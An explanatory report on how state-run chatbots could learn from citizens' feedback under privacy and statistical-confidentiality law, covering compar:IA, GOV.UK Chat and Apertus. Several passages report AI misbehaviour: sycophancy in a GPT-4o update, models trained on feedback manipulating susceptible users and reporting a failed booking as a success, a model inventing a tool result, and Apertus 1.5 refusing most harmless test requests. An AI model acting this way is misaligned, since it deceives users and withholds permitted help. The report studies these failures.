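# Learning alignment feedback from citizens under public-sector privacy rules

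## What do developers learn from a chatbot's users?

Alignment feedback is information from people about how well an AI system's responses serve them, which developers use to change the system's behaviour. Companies collect it from the users of their chatbots. Public institutions have also begun to run chatbots, some on commercial models and some on models they built themselves, to answer citizens' questions about pensions, schools, illnesses and the law. Statistical agencies have handled confidential answers from the public for much longer. They promise to use the answers only for statistics and never to publish them in a form that identifies a person. Whether a state-run AI service could learn from its users and still keep an equally strong promise depends, both technically and legally, on what the feedback contains and what happens to it in training.

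A chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce new text in reply to a prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows why imitating text is not enough, using the example of a misconception that half of all people hold: a model should be able to recognise it, but should not repeat it as true in half of its answers. Alignment is the further work of making a model's behaviour match what people want from it, including accuracy, safety and usefulness. Developers use two kinds of record for this work. Preference data show which of two or more responses a person judged better, or how a person rated a single response. Failure data record wrong, harmful or unhelpful responses, whether a user reported them or an engineer found them in the logs. The categories overlap, since a thumbs-down is both a rating and a sign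 that the response may have failed.

### The forms feedback takes

The paired vote is the most orderly form of user feedback. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a public website where visitors type any question, read answers from two unnamed models side by side, and vote for the better one, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. The designers chose comparison because a large crowd of strangers will not score answers by the same standard, but almost anyone can say which of two answers they prefer.

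Most chatbots show one answer at a time, and the usual feedback is a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or an emoji, which few users give. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model at Meta on heart-shaped "Love" reactions from the company's chatbot users, but only about one message in a thousand had received one.

Users reveal far more in their follow-up messages. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorts negative follow-ups into four types: the user rephrases the request, says the answer is wrong, says it is wrong and corrects it, or asks for something it left out. Estimates of how common feedback is differ widely. Liu and colleagues labelled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of users' later messages. For *WildReward* (2026), Peng, Qi and colleagues had a model classify 10,000 follow-ups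 and found that 82% contained no explicit feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Both teams used WildChat, a public collection of conversations whose users received free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for their logs, so the gap probably comes mostly from the teams' different definitions of feedback. Both teams found that praise was rare and complaints were more common.

Some signals involve no words, such as whether a user continues the conversation or returns the next day. These signals are plentiful but hard to interpret, since a user may leave because the answer was useless or because it gave them what they needed.

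### One vote on its way into a model

Suppose a widow asks a pension office's chatbot whether she would lose her survivor's pension by remarrying. Response A states the rule and names the form to send in, while response B advises her to see a lawyer. She votes for A, and the service keeps a record of her question, both responses and her choice.

To turn choices into numbers, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each response a score r, which engineers call its reward, and the difference between two scores fixes the chance that a person picks one over the other:

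P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores give 50%. If A scores one point higher, e^(−1) is about 0.37 and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that 73% of voters will choose A. A gap of three points gives 95%. Adding ten points to both scores changes nothing, because the prediction depends only on the gap.

Nobody knows the true scores, so developers train a second model to estimate them. This reward model is a language model with a new final layer, and it returns a single score for a question and one response. For each vote, the training program computes a loss, a measure of error, equal to −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), and adjusts the reward model to reduce it. The loss is 0.31 if the widow's choice already scores one point higher than the other response, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower, which leads to a larger adjustment. After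 many thousands of votes, the reward model can score responses that no person has rated. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the chatbot generates responses to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty of strength β keeps the chatbot close to its starting point, because the reward model is accurate only on text that resembles its own training data.

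Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues proved that the ideal result of the reinforcement-learning step already contains the reward. Apart from a term that depends only on the question, a response's reward equals β times the logarithm of a ratio: the probability that the trained model produces the response, divided by the probability that the starting model does. The extra term is the same for A and B, so it cancels when Bradley–Terry subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is a loss that a program can compute from the chatbot and a frozen copy of its earlier self:

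Loss = −log σ( β log [π(A|x) / π₀(A|x)] − β log [π(B|x) / π₀(B|x)] )

Here x is the question, A is the preferred response and B is the rejected one; π is the probability under the model in training and π₀ is the probability under the frozen copy. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one. At first, the two copies give the same probabilities, so the predicted chance of the widow's vote is 50%. If training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, then with β at 0.1 the gap becomes 0.14 and the prediction rises to about 53%. Training makes larger adjustments for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

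Both routes use the question and the two responses in training, as well as the vote, so the widow's plan to remarry becomes part of the training data.

Some newer methods learn from users' ordinary messages, without asking anyone to vote or rate anything. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) take a logged response, add the user's next message to the prompt, and recompute how likely each word of the response would have been. In one of their examples, a user asks for YES or NO, gets a full sentence and complains. The surplus words are less likely once the complaint is in the prompt, so training makes the model less likely to produce them. The gains were mostly modest. After training on 14,000 WildChat conversations, an 8-billion-parameter model rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a general test of answer quality, and from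 83.9 to 85.0 on a test of following instructions. A smaller model gained more on AlpacaEval 2.0 (37.9 to 46.1) but lost a little on hard mathematics and coding prompts.

### What users know and annotators do not

Developers have traditionally paid annotators, sometimes only a few, to compare responses under written guidelines. Chiang and colleagues count 143 people who contributed to a well-known set of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, and some 90,000 who voted on Chatbot Arena. When Peng and colleagues trained reward models on datasets of equal size, the data from ten times as many users consistently produced the better model.

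Language is the most obvious gap in developers' data. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) reports that French made up 0.16% of the training text of Meta's Llama 2 model and 1.5% of the conversations in a large open dataset from the team behind Chatbot Arena. The project it describes, the French government's site for comparing chatbots, exists largely to fill that gap, and about 89% of its data is in French.

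Users have local knowledge that is hard for developers to buy. An annotator can judge whether an answer about housing benefit reads well, but a claimant whose application the office has just refused is better placed to know whether the answer was right. Users also encounter rare errors that a test set is likely to miss. If an error occurs once in 50,000 questions, a test set of 5,000 prompts has about a one in ten chance of containing it, while a service that answers a million questions a month will produce it about 20 times, each time to a user who may notice.

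The evidence suggests that a strong model can find only some of these errors without user feedback. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) reports an experiment in which two models revised responses that real users had complained about, with and without seeing the complaint. The larger model fixed 70% of the problems without the complaint and 89% with it, while the smaller model fixed 26% and 53%. A third model graded the revisions, but its verdicts on these real conversations agreed only weakly with a human checker's (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In a more controlled experiment, where the researchers planted the errors, agreement rose to 0.81 and feedback still helped, raising the larger model's score from 86% to 96% and the smaller model's from 43% to 78%.

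The same experiments provide evidence against replacing users' feedback with an automatic grader. In the real conversations where only the revision that drew on the complaint had fixed the problem, the judge model picked that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. Liu and colleagues had earlier found that training on the content of complaints helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute disappointing results of this sort to judges failing to recognize the better response. That is plausible, but comparing revised responses does not show how a model would perform after being trained on them.

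### When approval misleads

Ratings also reflect what people like to hear. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the change partly to a new reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy and a trial with a small number of users looked good, so the company released the update. It began to withdraw it on April 28. In its first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded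 that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Several changes were made at once, so the effect of the thumbs data alone is unknown. Meta's experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of user feedback. Han and colleagues compared three versions of a model that differed only in the weight on predicted Love reactions. The heaviest weight raised the rate of reactions by 28%, from 0.1% of messages to 0.128%, and cut the helpfulness score by 16%. People tend to give hearts at the end of a friendly exchange, and the model learned to say goodbye more often. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, including some in conversations the user did not want to end. At a third of that weight, reactions rose by 9.7%, helpfulness fell by 4%, and the needless farewells did not appear.

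Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain why training strengthens a mild preference for agreement. Optimization increases any behaviour that is over-represented among high-scoring responses. They took questions in which the user states a false belief, generated 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Selecting the top-scoring response produced more sycophancy on those questions and less on the others. They conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, because that person may share the misconception. This would apply to citizens who rate replies to their own questions.

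Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found that users of Anthropic's Claude gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or taking over their personal decisions. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on thumbs-up signals from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with the rest. In a booking task, a model learned to report success after the booking had failed, since the user could not see the error. Results from simulated users are weak evidence of how often this would happen in practice, but a chatbot could just as easily give false reassurance to an applicant who cannot see whether a form has reached the right office.

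Developers also need to check complaints, because users often object when a model rightly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues found that leaving the labels on 572 such complaints uncorrected, in a dataset of about 186,000 records, reduced a reward model's accuracy at recognizing proper refusals from 90% to 29%.

### The informative part is often the private part

For a public body, complaints have an advantage over approval because an official can compare a complaint about a wrong deadline with the regulation, while a thumbs-up contains nothing to verify. But officials need details to check a complaint. For example, the widow might write back that the answer was wrong because her husband worked in Norway for nine years and died a month before the rules changed. Developers could then learn which rule the model missed, but a neighbour who read the message may also be able to recognize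 her. Without those details, developers would know only that somebody disliked an answer about pensions.

Rated conversations can also be unusually personal. At Meta, Love reactions clustered in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and each training example included up to ten turns of the preceding conversation. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as abuse or suicidal thoughts, in about one in 300 Claude conversations. They used rated conversations to analyse trends over time because Anthropic keeps those longer than ordinary ones. OpenAI concluded from its own episode that people had come to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice".

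Training with a reward model or DPO does not limit what a model retains about any one contributor. Developers have to add this limit separately, for instance through differential privacy, which bounds how much one person's data can change the trained model. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), which argues for continuous training on users' live conversations, lists privacy-preserving personalization as future work.

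## What do state-run AI services collect today?

None of three public AI projects in Europe trains a model on its own users' ratings. compar:IA, the French government's comparison site, collects votes and publishes them for others to train on. GOV.UK Chat, a British government chatbot, keeps its users' conversations for a year, and staff check samples for faults. Apertus, a language model that Swiss public institutions built from scratch, had the same kind of preference training as commercial models, but other AI models supplied the judgements.

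### compar:IA: votes for anyone to use

The French Ministry of Culture and DINUM, the state's digital directorate, opened compar:IA to the public in October 2024. A visitor ticks a box to consent to reuse of the data, then types any question or picks a suggested prompt, though fewer than 6% of queries use the suggestions. Two unnamed models answer, as on Chatbot Arena, and the visitor can continue the conversation, react to single messages or vote for the better conversation. The site then reveals the models' names and estimates how much electricity their answers used. Visitors receive no payment, ranking or badge. By February 7, 2026, they had submitted over 600,000 prompts and cast more than 250,000 votes, Termignon and colleagues report.

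The compar:IA site asks for no account, name or email address, and the only identifier it keeps is a short-term session ID. This makes it easy to take part, but people's privacy depends on what they type. Before publication, a language model flags conversations that probably contain personal or sensitive information. The site leaves out the flagged conversations, about 5% of the total, along with their votes and reactions. The team is looking into masking only the identifying words, but for now considers that too risky because masking may miss something, distort the meaning or leave the person recognizable.

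Everything else goes online under an open licence, on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, and on the French government's data portal. Anyone who finds personal information in the published data can report it, and the maintainers then delete the record by hand, although they cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded. The raw dataset is also on Hugging Face, where the team limits access to research. Termignon and colleagues give no error rate for the detector, so the 5% measures only how much it removed, and how much it missed is unknown.

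Because any prompt may be published online, users are often reluctant to enter confidential or work-related questions. Law and justice make up about 3.5% of the topic labels on compar:IA's prompts and health 3.2%, against 32% for science, technology and education together. Heavy use in schools probably explains part of the difference. That use is growing: PIX, a national platform for digital skills, has added compar:IA to its AI course, and the team expects more than 1.5 million students to use the site that way in 2026. Some visitors are also testing the models rather than looking for an answer they need. Someone who invents a pension question can judge whether the reply is clear, but not whether it fits a real case.

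It is also hard to know whom the votes represent. People already interested in AI are more likely to take part, and the site does not record age, occupation, education level or region, so analysts cannot reweight the votes to match the population. For fields such as public administration, Termignon and colleagues suggest separate arenas with a controlled group of participants, explicit consent and stricter access to the data. People might ask questions there that they now keep off the site, but these arenas would lose the anonymity and openness that made the site easy to run.

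Licences limit which votes developers can train on. In February 2026 the site offered 104 models, 29 of them proprietary. Outsiders may analyse the responses of the proprietary models and some of the others, but may not train on them. If the site paired its models evenly, nearly half of all votes would involve at least one proprietary model. Preference training uses the responses as well as the vote, so a developer who respects the licence cannot train on those votes. The developer could keep the question and generate new responses, but the citizen's vote would not apply to them. Some developers do train on the remaining data. In October 2025 the team surveyed people who had requested access, and eight of the 25 who replied reported training models on the data.

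### GOV.UK Chat: conversations kept for a year

GOV.UK Chat answers questions using the guidance on the British government's website. The Government Digital Service, which runs it, added it to the GOV.UK app without publicity on March 26, 2026, and officially launched it on May 14. In those seven weeks, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions, most often about tax, driving and transport, and benefits (Government Digital Service, *Answers in seconds, 24/7*, 2026). By then the app had 563,000 registered users, who can opt in to the chatbot after signing in (Trendall, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, 2026). Unlike many visitors to compar:IA, people who use GOV.UK Chat usually have a practical reason for asking.

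*DSIT: GOV.UK Chat* (2025), a transparency record from the Government Digital Service, is the agency's fullest account of its data practice. It was written for a four-week test with up to 2,000 users. When a question arrives, the software searches an index of about 100,000 government pages for passages with a similar meaning. It sends the question and the passages to Claude, Anthropic's commercial model, which writes an answer. The answer then goes through a further model check before the user sees it. The service stores the question, the answer and details of the model's individual responses in an encrypted database for 12 months. Members of the agency's AI team with permission can read this data.

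The Government Digital Service states in *GOV.UK Chat: privacy notice* (2025) that Claude runs on Amazon's servers in accounts the agency controls, and that Anthropic has no access to the questions. Amazon processes data for the agency, and Google does so for analytics. The notice gives the user's consent as the legal basis.

Users sign in to the app with One Login, the government's shared account system, and a code tied to that sign-in groups each person's conversations. The code lets people continue a conversation later and lets the agency measure how much each person uses the service. Users can clear their history from their phone, but the copy on the server stays until the 12 months are over. The code and the 12-month retention period both seem to have carried over from the test to the public service. After the launch, Freelance Informer's *Self-employed* quoted the term "unique identifier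 code" from the notice and reported the same 12-month period.

The agency can therefore hold a year of one person's questions under a single code, a practice compar:IA is deliberately designed to avoid. A question about redundancy pay may reveal little on its own, but more when linked to the same person's questions about debt and disability benefits. The code could also help protect people, because the agency can use it to find and delete everything one person has contributed. compar:IA has no such way to gather one visitor's conversations from different sessions.

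At the launch, the agency wrote that the system filters out any personal information users provide, but the transparency record describes a narrower filter. It detects details such as phone numbers, email addresses and payment card numbers by looking for common patterns, for example an @ sign between two pieces of text or a run of 16 digits. If the filter finds one, the service rejects the whole question and tells the user. The filter does not analyse meaning, and the widow's message about her husband's nine years in Norway contains none of the listed patterns, so it would probably pass and remain in the database for a year. The check on the finished answer might stop the chatbot from repeating her details, but the service would already have stored her question.

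The agency also has users agree not to enter personal data, and warns them that it will process any that the filter misses (*GOV.UK Chat: terms and conditions*, 2025). This agreement is weak protection when a correct answer depends on a person's circumstances. People also misjudge where they are writing. Staff had to remove personal information from a comment that a reader left on the agency's blog post about its pilots, which concerned support for the reader's children.

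The agency uses what it learns from conversations to improve the software around Claude, but does not train or fine-tune the model itself. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) explains how. In a web pilot, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions. Staff scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand, equal to about 4.5% of that total, and studied 29 conversations in detail. They also analysed 576 survey responses and asked 15 people to keep diaries. Staff noticed that some people received no answer because their questions were ambiguous, so they enabled the chatbot to ask for clarification. It now answers 88% of questions within its scope.

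Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90%. Subject experts and automated tools score the answers, counting one as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published guidance, so many of the failures are answers that cover only part of a question. The agency credits the improvement to its data scientists and better commercial models, and does not separate the contribution of users' conversations. The figures show that a service can improve a great deal without training on what its users write, but they don't measure how much more it would improve with that training.

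This method produces many examples of flawed answers but very little data on which answers users prefer. If accuracy stayed at 90%, the logs of the first 15,000 questions would contain more than a thousand flawed answers, which staff would still have to find. The agency's list of research methods does not include asking users to choose between competing answers, although users can send comments through the app or a contact form.

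The agency has also built test sets of example user questions, each paired with an ideal answer or the correct category. It does not publish them, and the transparency record does not show whether real users wrote the questions. The record also lists "previous question and answer examples" among the material the model uses to generate answers, without giving their source. If the agency took them from the logs, a citizen's question could influence the answers other people get without anyone training a model on it.

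GOV.UK Chat began with the technology behind ChatGPT and later switched to Claude. After such a switch, an agency can still use lessons it kept outside the model, such as test questions and search improvements, but it would have to repeat any training on the new model, if the supplier allowed it.

### Apertus: AI judges in place of citizens

Apertus is different because its builders control the training themselves. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, developed the model with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released the first version in September 2025. Public bodies provided most of the money, and partners such as the telecommunications company Swisscom also contributed, according to EPFL's release announcement, *Apertus*.

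According to the technical report on that version, *Apertus* (2025), the builders took about 380,000 prompts on uncontroversial matters from public datasets for preference training. They generated several responses to each prompt with their own model and others, then scored the responses with Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs annotated by a mixture of humans and AI. Human judgements therefore influenced the training only indirectly, through the reward model, and they did not come from Apertus's own users.

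For about 73,000 other prompts, mostly on controversial topics, the builders wanted a signal that reflected Swiss values, so they wrote the Swiss AI Charter, 11 articles on matters such as preventing harm, respecting privacy and keeping humans in control. A language model, Qwen3-32B, used the charter to rate each response from 1 to 9. The builders weighted each possible rating by the probability the model gave it, so a 60% probability of a 7 and a 40% probability of an 8 produced a score of 7.4. The model then compared the five best responses in pairs.

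The training algorithm converted scores into ranks. It compared each response with ten sample answers to the same prompt from the model as it was before preference training, and a response that scored at least as high as eight of them received a reward of 0.8. The algorithm can use people's rankings in the same way as a model's scores, so the method would have allowed the builders to replace the AI judge with a panel of Swiss residents for some of the prompts.

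The builders surveyed 163 Swiss residents on whether chatbots should follow each article of the charter, and counted only the roughly 88% who passed an attention check. Among respondents who took a side, agreement averaged 97.3%. That is strong support for the charter as a statement of principles, but few people would oppose accurate answers or the prevention of harm. The respondents did not rate any of the model's responses, and people who agree on a principle may still disagree about whether a particular answer follows it. Judgments of particular items also differed in a smaller exercise, in which volunteers from the two universities provided 800 labels to check how well a model could recognize controversial prompts. The volunteers were unanimous on only 52% of the items.

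Apertus learned from real people's conversations with other chatbots. In an earlier stage of training, when the model learned to imitate example answers, its builders used about 299,000 examples from WildChat. They also took some of the controversial prompts from PRISM, a public research dataset on how people's preferences between chatbot responses differ. A publicly built model can thus learn from private individuals without having its own users, and its builders then depend on the consent and filtering that other organizations arranged.

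Version 1.5, released in 2026, moved further towards automatic judges. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team kept the prompts from a public preference dataset and discarded the original responses and preference labels. For the larger model's first round of training, they generated new responses with 24 models of very different sizes. A judge model rated each response for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed a pair for DPO. Both sizes of Apertus then went through a round in which the model produced eight or 12 responses to each prompt, a smaller judge scored them for helpfulness, and training used the best and the worst.

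The smaller model went through one more training step, which closely follows Kleine Buening and colleagues' technique for learning from users' follow-up messages. In Apertus's version, a judge model writes the follow-up in place of a dissatisfied user. The judge reads a response together with the charter and suggests improvements.

The automatic judges worked well by the builders' own measures. Preference training raised the average score on the builders' development tests from 49.3% to 54.8% for the smaller model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the larger one. But both models also became much more cautious. On a test consisting mostly of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the smaller model refused 3.6% of requests before reinforcement learning and preference training and 81.5% afterwards. Some of those requests should be refused, so the increase is more informative than the final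 figure. The test revealed the problem, but user complaints would show which everyday questions the model now refuses.

Users did influence version 1.5 by reporting failures. People who had tried the first version said that its text broke down in long conversations, especially when they switched languages. The benchmarks had not measured this, so the team added an automatic check for repeated sequences of words. Xu and colleagues also gave the new model to 15 organizations a month before release, and engineers there found several technical faults, including one that allowed the larger model to invent the result of a tool it had called. Failure data like the reports about switching languages need not contain anything private, because developers who know when a fault occurs can write a test for it without the conversation in which someone first noticed it.

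The builders of Apertus have so little feedback from the public partly because they publish the model and other organizations run it in their own services. One such service is Alpha Chat, a chatbot from Current AI, an international partnership that promotes public alternatives to commercial AI. EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot* states that EPFL neither operates Alpha Chat nor manages its users' data. Any ratings or complaints there go to the operator first, and the builders would need an agreement to receive them.

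The builders also publish every dataset they train on and use no private sources, so that outsiders can inspect and repeat the training. If they trained on the widow's conversation, they would have to publish it under their own rules. They could ask citizens to agree to publication, as compar:IA does, but would then probably lose the same sensitive questions. Otherwise, they would have to accept some training data that outsiders cannot inspect.

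### Stated practice compared

The entries for GOV.UK Chat follow its privacy notice and transparency record of October 2025.

| | compar:IA | GOV.UK Chat | Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the project collects | Prompts, responses, votes and reactions | Questions, answers, details of model responses and usage analytics | Failure reports from users and testers; preference labels from AI models |
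| Legal basis stated | Consent to data reuse, through a checkbox | Consent under UK data protection law | Open licences for public datasets; no citizen votes involved |
| Identifier | Short-term session identifier | Code tied to the One Login sign-in | None for the AI-made labels |
| Retention | Long-term public archive, with removal on request if personal data slip through | 12 months | Not applicable to citizen votes, since there are none |
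| Training use | By outside developers, where licences allow | None | Preference training on AI-made labels; user reports inform tests |
| Publication | Open, minus about 5% of conversations; raw data for research only | Summary results; test sets unpublished | All training datasets, including preference pairs |

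## What do statistical agencies promise, and can chatbot feedback meet it?

Statistical agencies ask people about their income, their health and who lives with them, and the law restricts what the government may do with the answers. Under Principle 6 of the United Nations Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics, data about individuals must be "strictly confidential and used exclusively for statistical purposes". A state-run chatbot that made the same promise would have to satisfy more detailed national laws, which legislators wrote with questionnaires in mind.

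Two American statutes are especially detailed. The U.S. Code's *Title 13—Census* protects answers to the census and to the Census Bureau's surveys. The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA) of 2002, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents* (2022), covers information that any federal agency acquires under a pledge of confidentiality and only for statistics. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 223/2009 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) and section 39 of Britain's *Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007* contain the corresponding European rules. Together, these laws impose five duties that an auditor could check.

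### Five duties

The central duty is to use the data only for statistics. Title 13 allows Commerce Department staff to use census answers only for "the statistical purposes for which" people supplied them. CIPSEA defines a statistical purpose as "the description, estimation, or analysis of the characteristics of groups", without identifying their members. The definition also covers work on methods and resources that support such analysis. Under CIPSEA, a use is nonstatistical if it applies identifiable data to an administrative, regulatory, law-enforcement or judicial purpose that affects a particular person's rights or benefits. The EU regulation also requires that data be used only for statistics, unless the person has unambiguously consented to another use. The British section restricts disclosure but contains no general rule about use.

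Agencies must also not use answers against the people they concern. When the Census Bureau supplies copies of returns or special tabulations, section 8 of Title 13 forbids anyone to use them to the detriment of the respondent or anyone else they describe, except to prosecute violations of the census law. In its findings for CIPSEA's confidentiality rules, Congress describes a pledge as an assurance that information "will not be used against" people in any agency action (U.S. Code's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents*). CIPSEA also has a narrow exception that lets an agency give investigators evidence that somebody submitted false statistical information.

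The duty not to publish identifiable data covers more than names. Under CIPSEA, information is identifiable if someone could reasonably infer the respondent's identity from it, directly or indirectly. The EU test takes account of all the means a third party might reasonably use to identify the respondent. Under the British Act, information identifies a person if a reader can deduce who they are by combining it with any other published information. The widow's message about her husband's years in Norway contains no name, but a reader could find one in a local obituary.

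Only authorised people may see individual records. Title 13 limits access to sworn officers and employees. CIPSEA lets statistical agencies bring in outside researchers and contractors as "agents", who must agree in writing to follow the same laws and must work under the agency's control.

Finally, people who break these rules can go to prison. Wrongful disclosure of census answers carries up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $5,000, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Title 13*. CIPSEA sets the same maximum sentence and a fine of up to $250,000. The British maximum is two years. The EU regulation leaves sanctions to the member states and the European Commission.

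The British promise is weaker than it may sound to someone filling in a form. Section 39 does not apply to disclosures that another law permits, that a court orders, or that serve a criminal investigation in any country. Chris Pounder, a data protection trainer, told Information Age that the national statistics board could therefore disclose census data. The board had said it would not, but Pounder asked what would happen when its members changed.

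### Why agencies separate statistics from administration

The best-known American failure involved the 1940 census. After the attack on Pearl Harbor, the Census Bureau produced counts of residents of Japanese ancestry for small areas, which helped the army plan their removal from the West Coast. In March 1942 Congress passed the Second War Powers Act, which until 1947 allowed the Secretary of Commerce to share census information with other agencies for the war. The historians Margo Anderson and William Seltzer later found records showing that in 1943 the Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area.

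Confidentiality failed in 1943 because Congress had suspended it, and a future legislature could also suspend a promise to keep chatbot feedback confidential. The small-area counts of 1942 named nobody, so a ban on publishing identifiable data would not have stopped the army from using them. A public body that learns from its chatbot which neighbourhoods ask most about asylum or undeclared work would hold similar information, even if it had removed every name.

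A recent dispute over tax records shows what can happen to administrative data without statistical protection. In April 2025 the US Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security agreed that the tax authority, the IRS, would supply the addresses of people whom immigration officers were looking for. The IRS handed over about 47,000 addresses in August. In November a federal judge in Washington suspended the policy as probably unlawful, and the government appealed. Tax law also requires confidentiality, but it has exceptions for criminal investigations, and the two sides disagreed about how far those exceptions reached. CIPSEA has no comparable exception for immigration officers.

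Agencies also have a practical reason to keep the uses separate. Congress states in CIPSEA that declining trust in confidentiality pledges makes statistics less accurate and less complete, because people stop answering or stop telling the truth. Visitors to compar:IA already avoid confidential questions because the site may publish them. A claimant who believed the benefits office read the chatbot's logs would have even more reason to leave out the facts that make a question informative.

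Separation allows data to move into statistical agencies but restricts what they can send back. Under CIPSEA, federal agencies must give statistical agencies access to their data on request, as far as practicable, so that the statisticians can produce evidence for policy. In the EU, public bodies must let statistical offices use relevant administrative records free of charge. A benefits office may therefore send its files to the statisticians, but they may not send back what they learn about a particular claimant.

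### An ordinary chatbot log against the five duties

Suppose a government department runs a chatbot and keeps its conversations for several months, much as GOV.UK Chat does. Staff can read them to find faults, and a supplier hosts the database. The department follows ordinary data protection law but has made no statistical pledge.

| Duty | What an auditor would check | An ordinary log |
|---|---|---|
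| Statistical use only | Does every use describe or estimate something about groups? | Fails: staff also use it to run the service and investigate faults or abuse |
| No use against the person | Does a rule stop caseworkers and investigators from using it? | Fails: no statistical rule does |
| No identifiable publication | Could a reader work out who wrote a published passage? | Holds while the log stays private; uncertain once staff release extracts |
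| Authorised access | Has everyone with access accepted a legal duty of statistical confidentiality? | Partly met: the department controls access, but staff and suppliers have made no such commitment |
| Criminal penalties | Does wrongful disclosure carry the penalties of statistical law? | Fails: other offences may apply |

The department could fix some of these faults with contracts and training. For example, it could require written undertakings from its engineers, and CIPSEA's definition of an agent expressly includes contractors who maintain the systems that store the data.

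CIPSEA protects information that an agency acquires under a pledge of confidentiality and exclusively for statistics, so the agency must settle the purpose by the time it collects the data. A department that collected conversations to answer questions cannot turn its log into statistical data by making the pledge later. Even a statistical agency must keep data it collects for other purposes clearly separate from its statistical data, and must warn the public before collecting them.

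If the pension office keeps an ordinary log linked to the widow's account, a caseworker could treat her question about remarrying as a reason to check whether she has remarried, within the limits of data protection law. If CIPSEA covered the log, this would be an administrative use of identifiable data that affects her benefits, and an official who knowingly passed her question on would risk prosecution.

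### Is training a statistical purpose?

None of the legal definitions mentions training an AI model, and there are serious arguments on both sides.

The case for calling it statistical starts with the mathematics. The Bradley–Terry formula estimates how often people prefer one response to another. If 620 of 1,000 voters choose the response that names the right form, the fitted difference in scores is about 0.49, which is 62% expressed as log-odds. The calculation does not require anyone's name. Under CIPSEA, developing "models" can count as a statistical activity, and statistical agencies already train models on confidential text. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, for example, uses machine learning to assign codes to employers' written descriptions of workplace injuries.

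The U.S. Code's *Confidentiality of information* gives this side another argument. The 2008 version lets officials use certain farm data to develop aggregates if the supplier's identity is not discernible and "is not material to the intended uses". A developer who wants to know which pension answers confuse people does not need the widow's identity, but a fraud investigator would.

The main objection to treating training as statistical because it estimates group patterns is that almost all machine learning does this. A tax authority could train a fraud detector on millions of returns without using any names, then use it to decide whom to audit. If the method of calculation made training statistical, training the detector would count too, and the separation between statistics and enforcement would mean very little. The injury codes are different because the Bureau uses them to produce statistics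 about injuries. CIPSEA covers models that help describe groups, while a chatbot mainly answers individuals.

The example of 1,000 voters also makes chatbot feedback look more like ordinary statistics than it is. In a real log, most questions appear once, worded by one person and followed by that person's vote or complaint. A reward model combines many such records, but what it learns about pensions for widows of men who worked in Norway may come from a single person. Statisticians would normally withhold a table cell that described one respondent, but a developer cannot easily tell whether a trained model contains the equivalent.

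EU law is less favourable to training than CIPSEA. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3018 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) now defines use for statistical purposes as producing statistical results and analyses "by statistical authorities", including for research, or setting up sampling frames. A ministry's digital team is not normally a statistical authority. Even a statistical office would have to explain how a chatbot fits the regulation's definition of statistics as aggregated and representative information about a population, when the people who rate answers are self-selected. The preamble adds that agencies should never use such personal data to support decisions about a particular person.

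Operators have an incentive to stretch the definition. According to the same preamble, reusing personal data for statistics should not count as incompatible with the original purpose of collection. An operator that could call training statistical would therefore find it easier to justify reusing conversations people started only to get an answer. This gives regulators good reason to read the term narrowly.

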